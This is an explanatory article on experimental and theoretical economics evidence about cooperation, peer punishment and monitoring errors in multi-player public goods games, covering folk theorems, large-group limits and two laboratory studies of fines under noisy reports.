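# Experimental Evidence on Cooperation and Punishment in Noisy Multi-Player Games

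## The games, and what noise means in them

In a public goods game, several people can each pay towards something that benefits all of them, but each earns more by letting the others pay. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game to study how groups sustain cooperation, and over the past 25 years they have often added a stage in which players can pay to fine those who hold back. In most of these experiments, everyone sees exactly what everyone else did. Outside the laboratory, people and governments judge one another on less reliable evidence. Colleagues may overlook someone's contribution to joint work, and an inspector may misread the records of a state that has kept to a treaty. An agreement among several states to limit AI development would face the same difficulty. Experiments with noise build such mistakes into the game at a rate that the experimenter sets and usually announces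 to the players.

### The public goods game

In a common version, four players receive 20 tokens each. All four decide at the same moment how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever paid in. Each contributed token therefore brings 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, and this figure is the per-person return (the literature's "marginal per-capita return"). If c₁ to c₄ are the four contributions, player i earns

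20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6. The group receives 1.6 in total, a net gain of 0.6. The dilemma exists whenever the per-person return is below 1, so that each player earns more by free-riding, and the return times the number of players is above 1, so that the group gains from contributions.

| Other players who contribute all 20 | Earnings of a player who keeps 20 | Earnings of a player who contributes 20 |
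|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. A lone free-rider earns 44, while the three contributors earn 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all their tokens than by contributing them, but the group earns the least in total when everyone keeps them.

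Like the table, some experiments leave out partial contributions. When each player must contribute all or nothing, the game is an n-player prisoner's dilemma, which extends the two-person game to a group. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the others do. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, used this form with groups of three, 20 tokens and a per-person return of 0.5. Full cooperation earns each player 30. A lone defector earns 40, and the two remaining cooperators earn 20, the same as if nobody had contributed. They chose all-or-nothing contributions to make errors easy to explain to the players. A report either matches what someone did or shows the opposite.

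### Fines, and why contributions are the wrong score

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round. After seeing a report of what the others gave, a player may spend tokens to reduce the earnings of a chosen group member. Usually, each token spent destroys three of the target's. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) and *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) both used this 1:3 ratio. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, which used a different ratio, calls the choice essentially arbitrary and suggests that it interacts with the length of the game.

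Players who care only about their own money, and who know that the others do too, would never punish, because the punisher alone pays the cost while the whole group benefits if the target contributes more. Without the threat of a fine, nobody would contribute. Real players, however, do fine free-riders.

Fines are expensive for the group, though. In the four-player example, the free-rider's advantage is 12 tokens. Four punishment points remove that advantage and cost the contributors 4 tokens, so the group loses 16 tokens that round. Each point costs the group four tokens, while each extra token contributed adds only 0.6, so a point repays its cost only if it eventually draws out about seven more tokens of contributions. If everyone contributes everything but also gives and receives three points a round, each member ends up with 32 − 3 − 9 = 20 tokens, the same as in a group of complete free-riders.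 Contributions alone don't show this loss, so the sensible measure of group welfare is the net payoff, meaning earnings after the costs of giving and receiving punishment.

### Results when everyone sees the truth

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, supplied the baseline for most later work. Their 112 students played the four-player game above for ten rounds with fines and ten without, some in one order and some in the other. Some stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"), while others joined a new random group every round ("strangers"). Without fines, partners contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens and strangers 3.7. With fines, the averages were 17.0 and 11.5. In the last round without fines, 53 percent of partners and 75 percent of strangers gave nothing, whereas in the last round with fines, 82.5 percent of partners gave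 everything. Players mostly fined people who had given less than the others in their group. Partners fined for giving less than the maximum gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases.

The decline in contributions without fines is among the most reliable findings in the field. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace it to people who are willing to cooperate if others do but want to give somewhat less than the others. When many players give a little less than they expect others to give, the average contribution falls round after round, even if few of them intend to exploit anyone.

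In Fehr and Gächter's first round, groups with fines had net earnings about 40 percent lower than groups without. Partners were ahead by round four, strangers only by round nine, and in the last round the advantage was roughly 20 and 10 percent. (Their fines worked on a different scale, with each point taking a tenth of the target's income for that round.) *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong 2008) describes a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton that tested how long a game must last for groups with fines to recover their early losses. They put 207 people into fixed groups of three and told them that the game would last either ten rounds or fifty. In the ten-round games, the chance to fine raised contributions by 3.6 tokens a round and cut earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3.

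The common summary of that result, "punishment pays in the long run", is stronger than the wider evidence supports. A net gain takes time and does not always occur.

- Ambrus and Greiner also ran fifty rounds with accurate information. The usual 1:3 fines more than doubled contributions, from 5.6 tokens to 12.4, yet net payoffs rose only from 22.8 to 23.7, a difference well within chance. A harsher 1:6 fine with no upper limit did bring a clear gain, to 25.5.
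- Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, ran forty rounds. Groups with fines earned less at first, had caught up by the end, and were never significantly ahead.
- Engelmann and Nikiforakis found a gain over thirty rounds, with 27.7 tokens a round against 22.7 in the second half, but only where nobody could avenge a fine. Once players could strike back, some groups fell into feuds and the gain shrank to 24.3 against 22.7, too little to tell from chance.

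Most of these comparisons use ten to twenty groups per condition, so failing to find a gain is weak evidence that there is none. Long games are also rare. Sparks and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 237 basic public goods games in which only three studies went beyond thirty rounds.

The broadest test avoids some of these problems by varying many design features at once. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and sampled 360 combinations of fourteen features, including group size, number of rounds (up to thirty), per-person return and the price of a fine. They scored each group's net earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody did. Fines raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of tokens but lowered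 the score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second, pre-registered wave, the score fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68. Across clusters of similar designs, the effect on the score ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain, and whether players could talk to each other predicted the outcome better than any other feature. So even without noise, fines reliably raise contributions, but their effect on welfare depends on the setting.

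### Where the error enters

Noise can enter the game at several points, and the point matters as much as the rate.

Under monitoring noise, each player's choice has a known chance of being misreported to the others, but payoffs depend on the true choice, so errors change only what players believe. A cooperator reported as a defector is a false alarm, and a defector reported as a cooperator is a missed defection. Players who know their own earnings can work out the group's total contribution, so experimenters have to control what other information players receive. Ambrus and Greiner revealed true payoffs only at the end of the session. Grechenig and colleagues reported each player's earnings after every round, once the fining stage had closed, so players could then infer the total but not who had contributed what.

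Execution noise changes the act itself. A player chooses to contribute, but with a known probability the computer withholds the tokens. The others then lose money, 8 tokens each in the four-player example. They may see quite accurately that no contribution arrived, but they cannot see what the player intended. People may well feel differently about fining someone for this real but unintended harm than about fining someone who did no harm, as happens after a false alarm.

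With payoff noise, players' choices are carried out and reported correctly, but their earnings vary at random. Bereby-Meyer and Roth, in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (2006), added it to a prisoner's dilemma in which players saw each other's past actions perfectly. The players learned more slowly which actions earned more. In repeated play, this made it much harder for them to learn to cooperate. In one-time play against a succession of opponents, it increased cooperation by slowing the usual decline. We can infer little from these findings about what happens when reports are wrong, although both kinds of game are called "noisy".

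Monitoring noise comes in several forms. Ambrus and Greiner used one-sided error: a cooperator had a 10 percent chance of appearing as a defector, and a defector always appeared as one. A good report was therefore proof of cooperation, while a bad report was weaker evidence of defection in more cooperative groups. If half the players contribute, about 9 percent of bad reports are false alarms, compared with 47 percent if nine in ten contribute.

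Two-sided error adds missed defections to false alarms, which weakens deterrence further. In the four-player game, free-riding gains 12 tokens. Suppose every bad report brings the same fine. With 10 percent false alarms alone, a defector always pays the fine and a cooperator pays it one round in ten, so the fine must exceed 12 / 0.9, or about 13.3 tokens. If one defection in ten also escapes notice, the fine must exceed 12 / 0.8 = 15 tokens. Grechenig and colleagues used a two-sided design with graded contributions. Each report was accurate with a probability of 90 or 50 percent, depending on the session, and otherwise showed some other number between 0 and 20 at random. A wrong report therefore always understates a contribution of 20, showing 9.5 on average, and always overstates a contribution of 0.

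Finally, noisy signals can be public or private. A public signal is one report that everybody sees, as in Ambrus and Greiner's game. Private signals, which Grechenig and colleagues used, come separately to each observer, so observers can disagree. At 90 percent accuracy, all three observers see a player's true contribution 73 percent of the time, and at 50 percent accuracy, one time in eight. A cooperator whose contribution is misreported by a public signal can see the error and understand why she was fined. If signals are private, she cannot tell whether the punisher saw a wrong number or acted out of spite. Some players do deliberately punish people whom they know or believe to have cooperated, which is called antisocial punishment. *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes it as rare among subjects from the United States and Britain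 and quite common in places such as Greece and Oman. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared accurate, noisy public and noisy private reports in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players sustained cooperation under all three, but their strategies differed and were more lenient where reports could be wrong.

### Fixed groups, strangers and the withdrawal of cooperation

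Strangers who meet only once can respond to a bad report by fining the person or doing nothing. Members of a fixed group can also wait for more reports, since one bad report is weak evidence and a run of them is strong. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a steady cooperator has a one in a thousand chance of getting bad reports in three rounds out of three. Many fixed-group experiments are designed so that players cannot build up a record on anyone. Fehr and Gächter, Ambrus and Greiner, and Grechenig and colleagues all shuffled the players' labels or screen positions every round to keep reputations and grudges from forming. Rand and colleagues kept identities fixed for fifty rounds, and their groups with fines earned more than groups without in the second half of the game, even after subtracting the cost of the fines.

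Players in fixed groups can also respond by no longer contributing, which is their only response in games without a fining stage. With two players, this affects only the intended target, but in a larger group, as Rand and colleagues point out, it hurts every other member. In the earlier example, the lone free-rider earns 44 tokens and the three contributors earn 24 each. If one contributor responds by keeping her tokens, the free-rider drops to 36, but the other two contributors also drop, from 24 to 16, while she rises to 36. A fine of three points would instead cost the free-rider 9 tokens and her 3, without affecting the others.

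A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until a bad signal arrives, then stops for a set number of rounds or for good. When the signal is accurate, this threat can sustain cooperation. When the signal is false and all four players were contributing, the player who stops becomes the only defector. The other three then earn 24 tokens each instead of 32, and if they stop contributing too, everyone earns 20.

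## What theory says about noise and the number of players

A trigger strategy deters free-riding when a player would lose more from the collapse of cooperation than they would gain from one round of free-riding. In the four-player game, a lone free-rider gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32). If the others then stop contributing for good, the free-rider loses 12 tokens in every later round (20 instead of 32), so the threat works only if the players expect enough later rounds.

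Experimenters who study such threats usually let a computer decide after each round, with a known probability, whether the group plays another. Theorists call this probability the discount factor, δ. They also use δ to represent impatience, since a token is worth less today if it may never arrive or will arrive late. If everyone uses the permanent trigger, then on average over the whole game a player who always contributes earns 32 / (1 − δ) tokens, and a player who free-rides from the start earns 44 + 20δ / (1 − δ). Contributing earns at least as much whenever δ is 0.5 or more.

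Group size barely matters as long as the reports are accurate. If the pool is always multiplied by 1.6, so that the per-person return shrinks as players join, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation rises from 0.50 with four players to 0.58 with ten, and it never exceeds 0.63.

A known final round removes the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish after the last round, so selfish players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round. However, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a long game with a known end can still support cooperation if the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

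### Price wars without a cheat

With accurate reports, nobody has to carry out the threat of punishment. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how errors change this. It modelled a cartel whose members hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price also moves with demand, which no firm observes. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly overproduced, or only that demand fell.

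The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then resume the cartel. The cartel holds if the extra profit a firm would make by producing slightly more exactly balances the expected loss from a slightly higher risk of setting off a price war.

In this equilibrium "no firm ever defects from the cartel", so when the price drops, every firm knows that weak demand caused it. They fight the price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm would gain by overproducing from then on. Once the war has begun, a single firm can't gain by restricting its own output. Because the firms sell an identical product at one price, they also can't punish only the firm they suspect, so the price war hurts them all.

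Green and Porter illustrate the cost with a trade association that publishes prices weekly. If the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, recurrent price wars sustain collusion, though economists had often read them as a sign that it was failing.

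The same thing happens in a public goods game with public reports. Suppose four players face Ambrus and Greiner's 10 percent false-alarm rate and stop cooperating for good after any bad report. A round of full cooperation passes without a false alarm with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If δ is 0.9, so that the game lasts ten rounds on average, each player can expect 229 tokens in total, compared with 320 if reports were accurate and 200 if nobody ever cooperated. The false alarms eliminate three quarters of the gain from cooperating, even though nobody cheats.

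### How false alarms add up

Larger groups produce more false alarms because more players can be misreported. If each of n cooperators has an independent 10 percent chance of a bad report, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table gives this chance and the lowest δ at which the threat of permanent defection after any bad report sustains cooperation, with the multiplier fixed at 1.6 for every group size.

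| Players, all cooperating | At least one false alarm in a round | Lowest δ, accurate reports | Lowest δ, 10% false alarms | Two bad reports in a row on the same player, in a given pair of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 6 | 47% | 0.55 | none | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.58 | none | 10% |

The fourth column is the third divided by the chance of a round without a false alarm. With six or more players, the result is above 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Cooperation under this rule is then so short-lived that the threat of losing it no longer deters anyone from defecting.

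The effect of adding players depends heavily on whether the per-person return changes with group size. If it stays at 0.4, ten cooperators earn 80 tokens each per round and would lose 60 of them if cooperation collapsed, and the permanent trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.48. Experiments on group size therefore have to state whether they hold the per-person return fixed.

Players can be more patient and respond only after two bad reports in a row on the same player. In a given pair of rounds, the chance that one cooperator gets two bad reports is 1 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten does is about 10 percent, compared with 65 percent for a single bad report. The errors still accumulate. Over twenty rounds, there is about an 83 percent chance that players will treat at least one of ten steady cooperators as a defector.

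Waiting also gives a real defector an extra round before anyone responds. In the four-player game, the defector gains another 12 tokens in that round and each of the others loses another 8. A calculating player can do better still by defecting every second round. Two bad reports in a row then occur only when a round of cooperation in between produces a false alarm, which happens one time in ten. Players can catch this pattern by counting bad reports over a longer stretch, but they then respond even more slowly.

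### What the folk theorem promises

Permanent triggers are crude, and players have infinitely many other strategies. Folk theorems describe which average payoffs these strategies can sustain in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, when information is accurate and players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than they could secure alone. With more than two players, they also require a "full dimensionality" condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. In the four-player game, a player can always secure 20 tokens a round by keeping everything.

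*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the result to noisy public signals. Its central condition is that the game has some combinations of actions at which, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other, so the group can tell them apart. Separate reports on each player meet this condition, since a defection by Anna makes bad reports on her more likely and does not affect reports on Ben. A single yes/no report on whether somebody defected fails it, because the report looks the same whoever was responsible. Green and Porter's firms have a similar problem, because the price does not show which firm deviated.

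This condition does not include the error rate. Reports that are wrong 40 percent of the time satisfy it as well as reports that are wrong 1 percent of the time, but they require players to be more patient. The theorem holds in the limit as δ approaches 1 and does not specify how close to 1 δ must be.

Theory also doesn't predict which of the very many equilibria people will reach. Everyone keeping all their tokens forever is always an equilibrium. If δ is at least 0.75 and reports are accurate, it is also an equilibrium for three players to contribute in every round while the fourth never does. The three earn 24 tokens each a round, which is better than the 20 they would get if the arrangement collapsed. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, remark that equilibria lose much of their predictive power when there are so many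 of them. Real players face strategic uncertainty because each may be willing to cooperate but doubt that the others will choose the cooperative equilibrium.

The players must also know how the signals work, for instance that a cooperator normally gets one bad report in ten. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, found conditions under which a folk theorem holds even if players are unsure of both the payoffs and how actions produce signals. Private signals are harder to analyze because observers can disagree. Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, proved a folk theorem for private signals that are almost public, meaning that observers nearly always agree.

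### When the group is large

The folk theorem holds the number of players fixed and lets their patience grow. Pai and colleagues instead fixed patience, δ, and asked what happens to equilibria as the number of players grows.

Their argument starts from the reason why a player forgoes a tempting gain today, which is fear of what the others will do once they see the signals. If one player's choice hardly changes the signals, there is little to fear. To measure the change, they borrowed a definition from research on data privacy. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if a change in one player's action can alter the probability of any event in the signals by at most a factor of e^ε, plus γ. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no equilibrium can then ask a player to give up more in a round than

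δ / (1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

Suppose that an inspector publishes the contribution of one randomly chosen player each round, and that the players learn nothing else, even from their earnings. A free-rider among n players changes the published report with probability at most 1/n, so ε is 0 and γ is 1/n. With δ at 0.9, the limit is 9/n. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, a player gains about 0.38 on the same scale by keeping their endowment instead of contributing it. With 24 or more players, the limit is below this gain, so no equilibrium has everyone contributing. If the inspector instead audited a fixed share of the group, the limit would not shrink as the group grew.

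Pai and colleagues show that many natural signals behave like the single audit. When all players see only a noisy count of how many people took each action, or a noisy market price, the limit falls towards zero as the group grows. Their theorem also covers private signals, with a slightly weaker conclusion. It rules out equilibria that are worse than one-time play as well as those that are better.

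Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let group size, patience and information vary together. They measure patience by the discount rate, 1 − δ, which in an experiment is the chance that the game stops after any given round. They measure information by channel capacity, the largest amount by which seeing the signal can reduce an observer's uncertainty about what all the players did. A yes/no report has a capacity of at most 0.69 in their units (one bit), and ten yes/no reports, one on each of ten players, have at most ten times as much.

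The main result is that cooperation is impossible when the information per player, C/N, is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ, where C is channel capacity and N is the number of players. At a discount rate of 0.1, if a group of ten shares a single yes/no report each round, the information per player is 0.069, a little below that rate. For a thousand players it is 0.0007, less than a hundredth of the discount rate. With a separate report on each player, it can be 0.69 whatever the size of the group. Platforms that rate each seller separately have this kind of monitoring, unlike producers who watch only a market price or fishers who watch only the state of a shared stock.

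The theorem assumes that errors strike each player independently and in both directions, with some minimum probability. Without noise, one shared yes/no report on whether anyone defected is enough for a group of any size, because a single defector always changes it. Independence is essential because, with independent errors in a large group, someone nearly always appears to have defected already, so one more defection rarely changes the report. The theorem does not cover Ambrus and Greiner's design, where errors run in only one direction. The result is also an average over players, so it does not apply where only one of them is tempted. For example, a thousand customers can keep one seller honest by watching only that seller.

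This limit depends mainly on how much information exists, not on who sees the signals. It still holds if the signals are private, or if only a mediator sees them and then advises the players.

The converse nearly holds. If each player has an independent chance of a public audit in every round, a folk theorem applies as long as (1 − δ)N log N / C is small. The proof in effect keeps a separate account for each player. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, for example, a good report could add 1 point and a bad report subtract 9, so that a cooperator's balance averages zero. After 100 rounds, a cooperator's balance would typically be within about 30 points of zero, while a player who defected and was caught in every round would be at −900. The group can then shift future earnings towards or away from each player according to the balance, and patient players lose very little to errors.

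Groups that can only punish everyone at once do far worse. Suppose each report of a player's action has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, whether the player contributed or defected. If ten players all stop contributing after three or more bad reports in a round, cooperation collapses in 7 percent of rounds even when everyone contributes, and one defector raises the chance of collapse to 21 percent. With 100 players and a threshold of 15 bad reports, the chance of collapse when everyone contributes is also about 7 percent, but one defector raises it only to 11 percent.

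That difference determines whether collapses can deter free-riding. With a multiplier of 1.6, even infinitely patient players in the group of ten would need collapses of 36 rounds, and would earn 23.4 tokens a round on average instead of 32. In the group of 100, no collapse is long enough, because longer collapses also reduce the future gains from cooperation. Stricter thresholds trigger fewer collapses by mistake, but those collapses must be longer. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, for collective punishment of any kind, the patience required grows exponentially with the size of the group. As an example of individual punishment, they cite Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers and fines offenders.

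### What a laboratory can test

Experimenters can hardly refute the folk theorem, since almost any pattern of play is an equilibrium of some kind when players are patient. The limits that theory places on cooperation are easier to test. If a group keeps cooperating where no equilibrium allows it, the players must care about something other than their own earnings, or misunderstand the game. Fehr and Gächter's partners cooperated in this way when they contributed without fines in a game of known length.

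Several predictions can be tested with small groups. An experimenter can vary the chance of another round to see whether cooperation responds, and whether errors raise the chance that players need in order to cooperate. Theory predicts that groups using trigger strategies will stop contributing after a false alarm, even when everyone can tell it was false, and resume later without anyone apologizing. People often use more lenient strategies in such games, as Aoyagi and colleagues found with two players.

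Experimenters can also give two groups equally accurate information in different forms, either one pooled report or a separate report on each member. Theory predicts that the gap between the two groups will widen as they grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest testing whether targeted punishment outperforms collective punishment in large groups when information is scarce. They cite one experiment with public monitoring in which larger groups cooperated less, but that comparison alone cannot separate the effect of information from the effects of other things that change with group size.

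Their theorem gives almost no numerical guidance for groups of laboratory size. It limits the average gain that players forgo to

κ × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N )

as a share of the range of payoffs, where κ is √2 (1 − 2π) / π and π is the error rate. At 10 percent errors κ is 11.3. With δ at 0.9 and one shared yes/no report, the formula rules out full cooperation in the 1.6 game only above roughly 5,400 players. True limits may bind much earlier, as the audit example does at 24, but for groups of three to ten the theorem leaves the question to experiment.

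## Experiments in which players fine one another under noise

In theory, groups cope with errors far better if they can punish individuals, as fines allow, than if they can only stop cooperating with everyone. But after a false alarm, the person fined is a cooperator, and the models leave out how she will feel about it. Two teams tested this independently around 2010. Grechenig and colleagues varied how often the reports were wrong, while Ambrus and Greiner kept the false-alarm rate at 10 percent and varied the size of the fines.

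### More errors, more fines

Grechenig and colleagues recruited 192 people, nearly all students, at the University of Bonn and put them in 48 fixed groups of four. The groups played the standard four-player game for ten rounds. Each player received a private report on each of the other three. In three conditions players could fine each other, and the reports were accurate 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time. In a fourth, the reports were accurate 50 percent of the time and players could not fine each other. Each condition had twelve groups. For a comparison with neither fines nor errors, the researchers reused data that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had collected with the same game in the same laboratory.

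Players also received ten extra tokens a round, which they could keep or spend on fines but not contribute. Each player therefore earned 30 tokens if nobody contributed or fined, and 42 under full cooperation without fines.

Players fined more as the reports became less reliable. The researchers had expected them to fine less, because players who shared lawyers' long-held view that it is better to let several guilty people go than to punish one innocent person would hold back when in doubt. In the table, a "decision" is one player's choice about one other member in one round, and the last two columns show earnings as a percentage, with 30 tokens as 0 percent and 42 tokens as 100 percent.

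| Reports accurate | Fines allowed | Contribution | Decisions to fine | Points per decision | Earnings | Possible gain achieved, rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 0.28 | 36.7 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 0.36 | about 35.5 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 0.46 | 31.2 | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | no | 8.8 | – | – | 35.3 | 54% | 34% |
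| 100% | no | 9.2 | – | – | about 35.5 | 55% | 37% |

Players fined twice as often when half the reports were wrong as when all were right. Each fine was smaller, 1.84 points on average instead of 2.20, but the total still rose. The rise has a p-value of 0.043, so if accuracy made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred. Groups whose reports were 90 percent accurate fell between the other two on both measures, and with only twelve groups per condition the researchers could not tell them apart from either.

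When reports were 50 percent accurate, the option to fine lowered earnings, a loss players could have avoided by not fining anyone. The option raised contributions by 2.5 tokens per player, which added 1.5 tokens to each player's earnings, but sending and receiving fines cost each player 5.5 tokens. Groups that could fine earned 31.2 tokens a round, against 35.3 for groups with equally inaccurate reports and no fines (p = 0.007). The loss persisted in the second half of the game, when groups with fines achieved 8 percent of the possible gain and groups without fines achieved 34 percent.

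When reports were 90 percent accurate, contributions hardly differed from those under fully accurate reports, and the damage came through the fines. Groups with fully accurate reports did much better in the second half than in the first, while groups with 90 percent accuracy did not improve. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that even very little noise has profound consequences for welfare, but their data support a weaker claim. The second-half gap between the 90 and 100 percent groups (44 against 69 percent) has a p-value of 0.072. The 90 percent groups were also still somewhat ahead of the groups without fines, though chance could explain that lead (p = 0.162). The data do support the conclusion that a 10 percent error rate removed most of the clear advantage that fines had gained by the second half.

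Even a 10 percent error rate matters, because a group of four generates twelve private reports a round, and at least one of them is wrong in 72 percent of rounds.

### Why players fined more

Players fine more under noise partly because errors make some cooperators appear to have contributed little. Players who respond to low reports as they normally would will therefore fine more often. Consistent with this, once Grechenig and colleagues controlled in their regressions for how far each reported contribution fell below the punisher's own, players in the noisy conditions no longer fined significantly more than players with accurate reports.

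Players took some account of the errors, but in an unhelpful way. At 50 percent accuracy, fines rose only about a third as steeply with the reported shortfall as they did when reports were accurate, so apparent free-riders were punished less. Players who seemed to have given slightly too little were punished more. Players trusted each report less but still acted on it, so they imposed more fines and aimed them less well.

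A careful player could have learned more even from these reports. Because wrong reports showed random numbers, a cooperator was reported as giving nothing only 2.5 percent of the time at 50 percent accuracy. Suppose nine players in ten give 20 tokens and the tenth gives nothing. A report of 0 is then correct 69 percent of the time, and a report of 7 is always false. Players who fined only on reports of 0 would mostly have fined free-riders. Actual contributions were more spread out, which made the players' task harder than in this example.

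### Larger fines

Ambrus and Greiner ran the all-or-nothing game for much longer. Their 339 students at the University of New South Wales played fifty rounds in fixed groups of three. Each player earned 20 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did. The public record of contributions was accurate in half the conditions. In the other half, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of being recorded as no contribution.

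Within each half, players in some groups could not fine one another. Others had "regular" fines at the usual 1:3 ratio, and these could not exceed what the target had earned from the public goods game in that round. The rest had "strong" fines at 1:6 with no such limit, so a player could end a round with a loss. Each of the six conditions had 18 to 20 groups.

| Fines | Records | Contribution | Points sent per player per round | Net payoff |
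|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accurate | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| None | 10% false alarms | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| Regular | accurate | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Regular | 10% false alarms | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| Strong | accurate | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Strong | 10% false alarms | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

Regular fines under noise gave the worst result in the table. Players sent more than twice as many points as they did with accurate records, contributed less, and earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined. In the experiments with accurate information, fines tended to raise net payoffs only after many rounds. Under noise, net payoffs levelled off in the second half of the fifty rounds, which suggests that a longer game would not have helped these groups.

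Under noise, groups with regular fines earned less on average than groups with no fines (19.1 tokens against 22.0), but the evidence that the fines caused the difference is mixed. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) call the decrease significant in their abstract, based on a regression that uses every player's earnings in every round and allows for group members influencing one another. A simpler test, which ranks the 39 group averages and compares the ranks between conditions, gives p = 0.319. A few groups that fined very heavily could explain the mismatch, since they would lower the mean without much affecting the ranks. The evidence is stronger that noise cut net payoffs where regular fines were available (p = 0.024) and that, under noise, groups with regular fines earned less than groups with strong ones (p = 0.033).

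Strong fines raised contributions under noise from 4.0 tokens to 16.0, but welfare rose little. The extra contributions were worth 6.0 tokens a round to each player and the fines cost about 4.6, and the researchers could not distinguish the remaining gain from zero (p = 0.133). They describe the relation between the severity of fines and welfare as U-shaped, with the middle option the worst, but three points are weak evidence for that shape.

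When records were accurate, groups that both began and ended with everyone contributing never fined anyone. Under noise with strong fines, similar groups kept paying for a small number of fines throughout. Under noise with regular fines, no group both began and ended with everyone contributing.

Bad records also become less reliable as fines raise contributions. With regular fines under noise, 48 percent of choices were contributions, so about 8 percent of bad records were false. With strong fines, contributions rose to 80 percent of choices and the share of false bad records rose to 29 percent. Players hardly adjusted their fines in response. Under strong fines, a player with a bad record received about 1.7 points, whether or not the record could be wrong.

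### How wrongful fines erode cooperation

Both teams examined how players responded in the round after a fine. Grechenig and colleagues found that each point received raised the next contribution by about 0.7 tokens among players who had actually given less than their group's average, and lowered it by about 0.5 tokens among those who had given the average or more. In Ambrus and Greiner's all-or-nothing game, a point from a regular fine made a free-rider roughly 4 percentage points more likely to contribute in the next round and a contributor roughly 10 percentage points less likely.

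These reactions did not differ detectably between noisy and accurate conditions in either study. The possibility of mistakes doesn't seem to make people discount the fines they receive. Noise instead does harm by changing how many fines contributors receive.

In the Sydney data, a player who contributed received an average of 0.21 points a round with regular fines and accurate records. Under noise, a contributor had a 90 percent chance of a good record, which brought 0.41 points, and a 10 percent chance of a bad one, which brought 2.24. The average was therefore 0.59 points a round, nearly three times as many. Free-riders also received more, 2.24 points instead of 1.34, so the proportion of all points that went to contributors stayed at about a fifth. But there were many more wrongful fines in total, and each one pushed a contributor towards giving up.

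Fines on players with good records account for about 0.37 of those 0.59 points, and false alarms for only 0.22. A good record proved that a player had contributed, since free-riders never got one. Yet players with good records received almost twice as many points under noise as they did when records were accurate (p = 0.030). Ambrus and Greiner suggest that some players were punishing older offences and that others were simply antisocial. They note that contributors were fined even in the first round, when nobody had anything to avenge. The shuffled labels also made it hard to target anyone for revenge. Ambrus and Greiner did not test why noise should make people readier to fine proven contributors. Players who have just been fined because of a false alarm may retaliate against whoever is there.

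Each point of a fine discouraged contributors about two thirds less when their public records were wrong, and they could therefore see why others had fined them, than when their records were right. Because the computer decided at random whose record would be wrong, this is the best evidence in either study that a fine discourages contributors less when they can see the reason for it. In Bonn, where reports were private, players had no such explanation.

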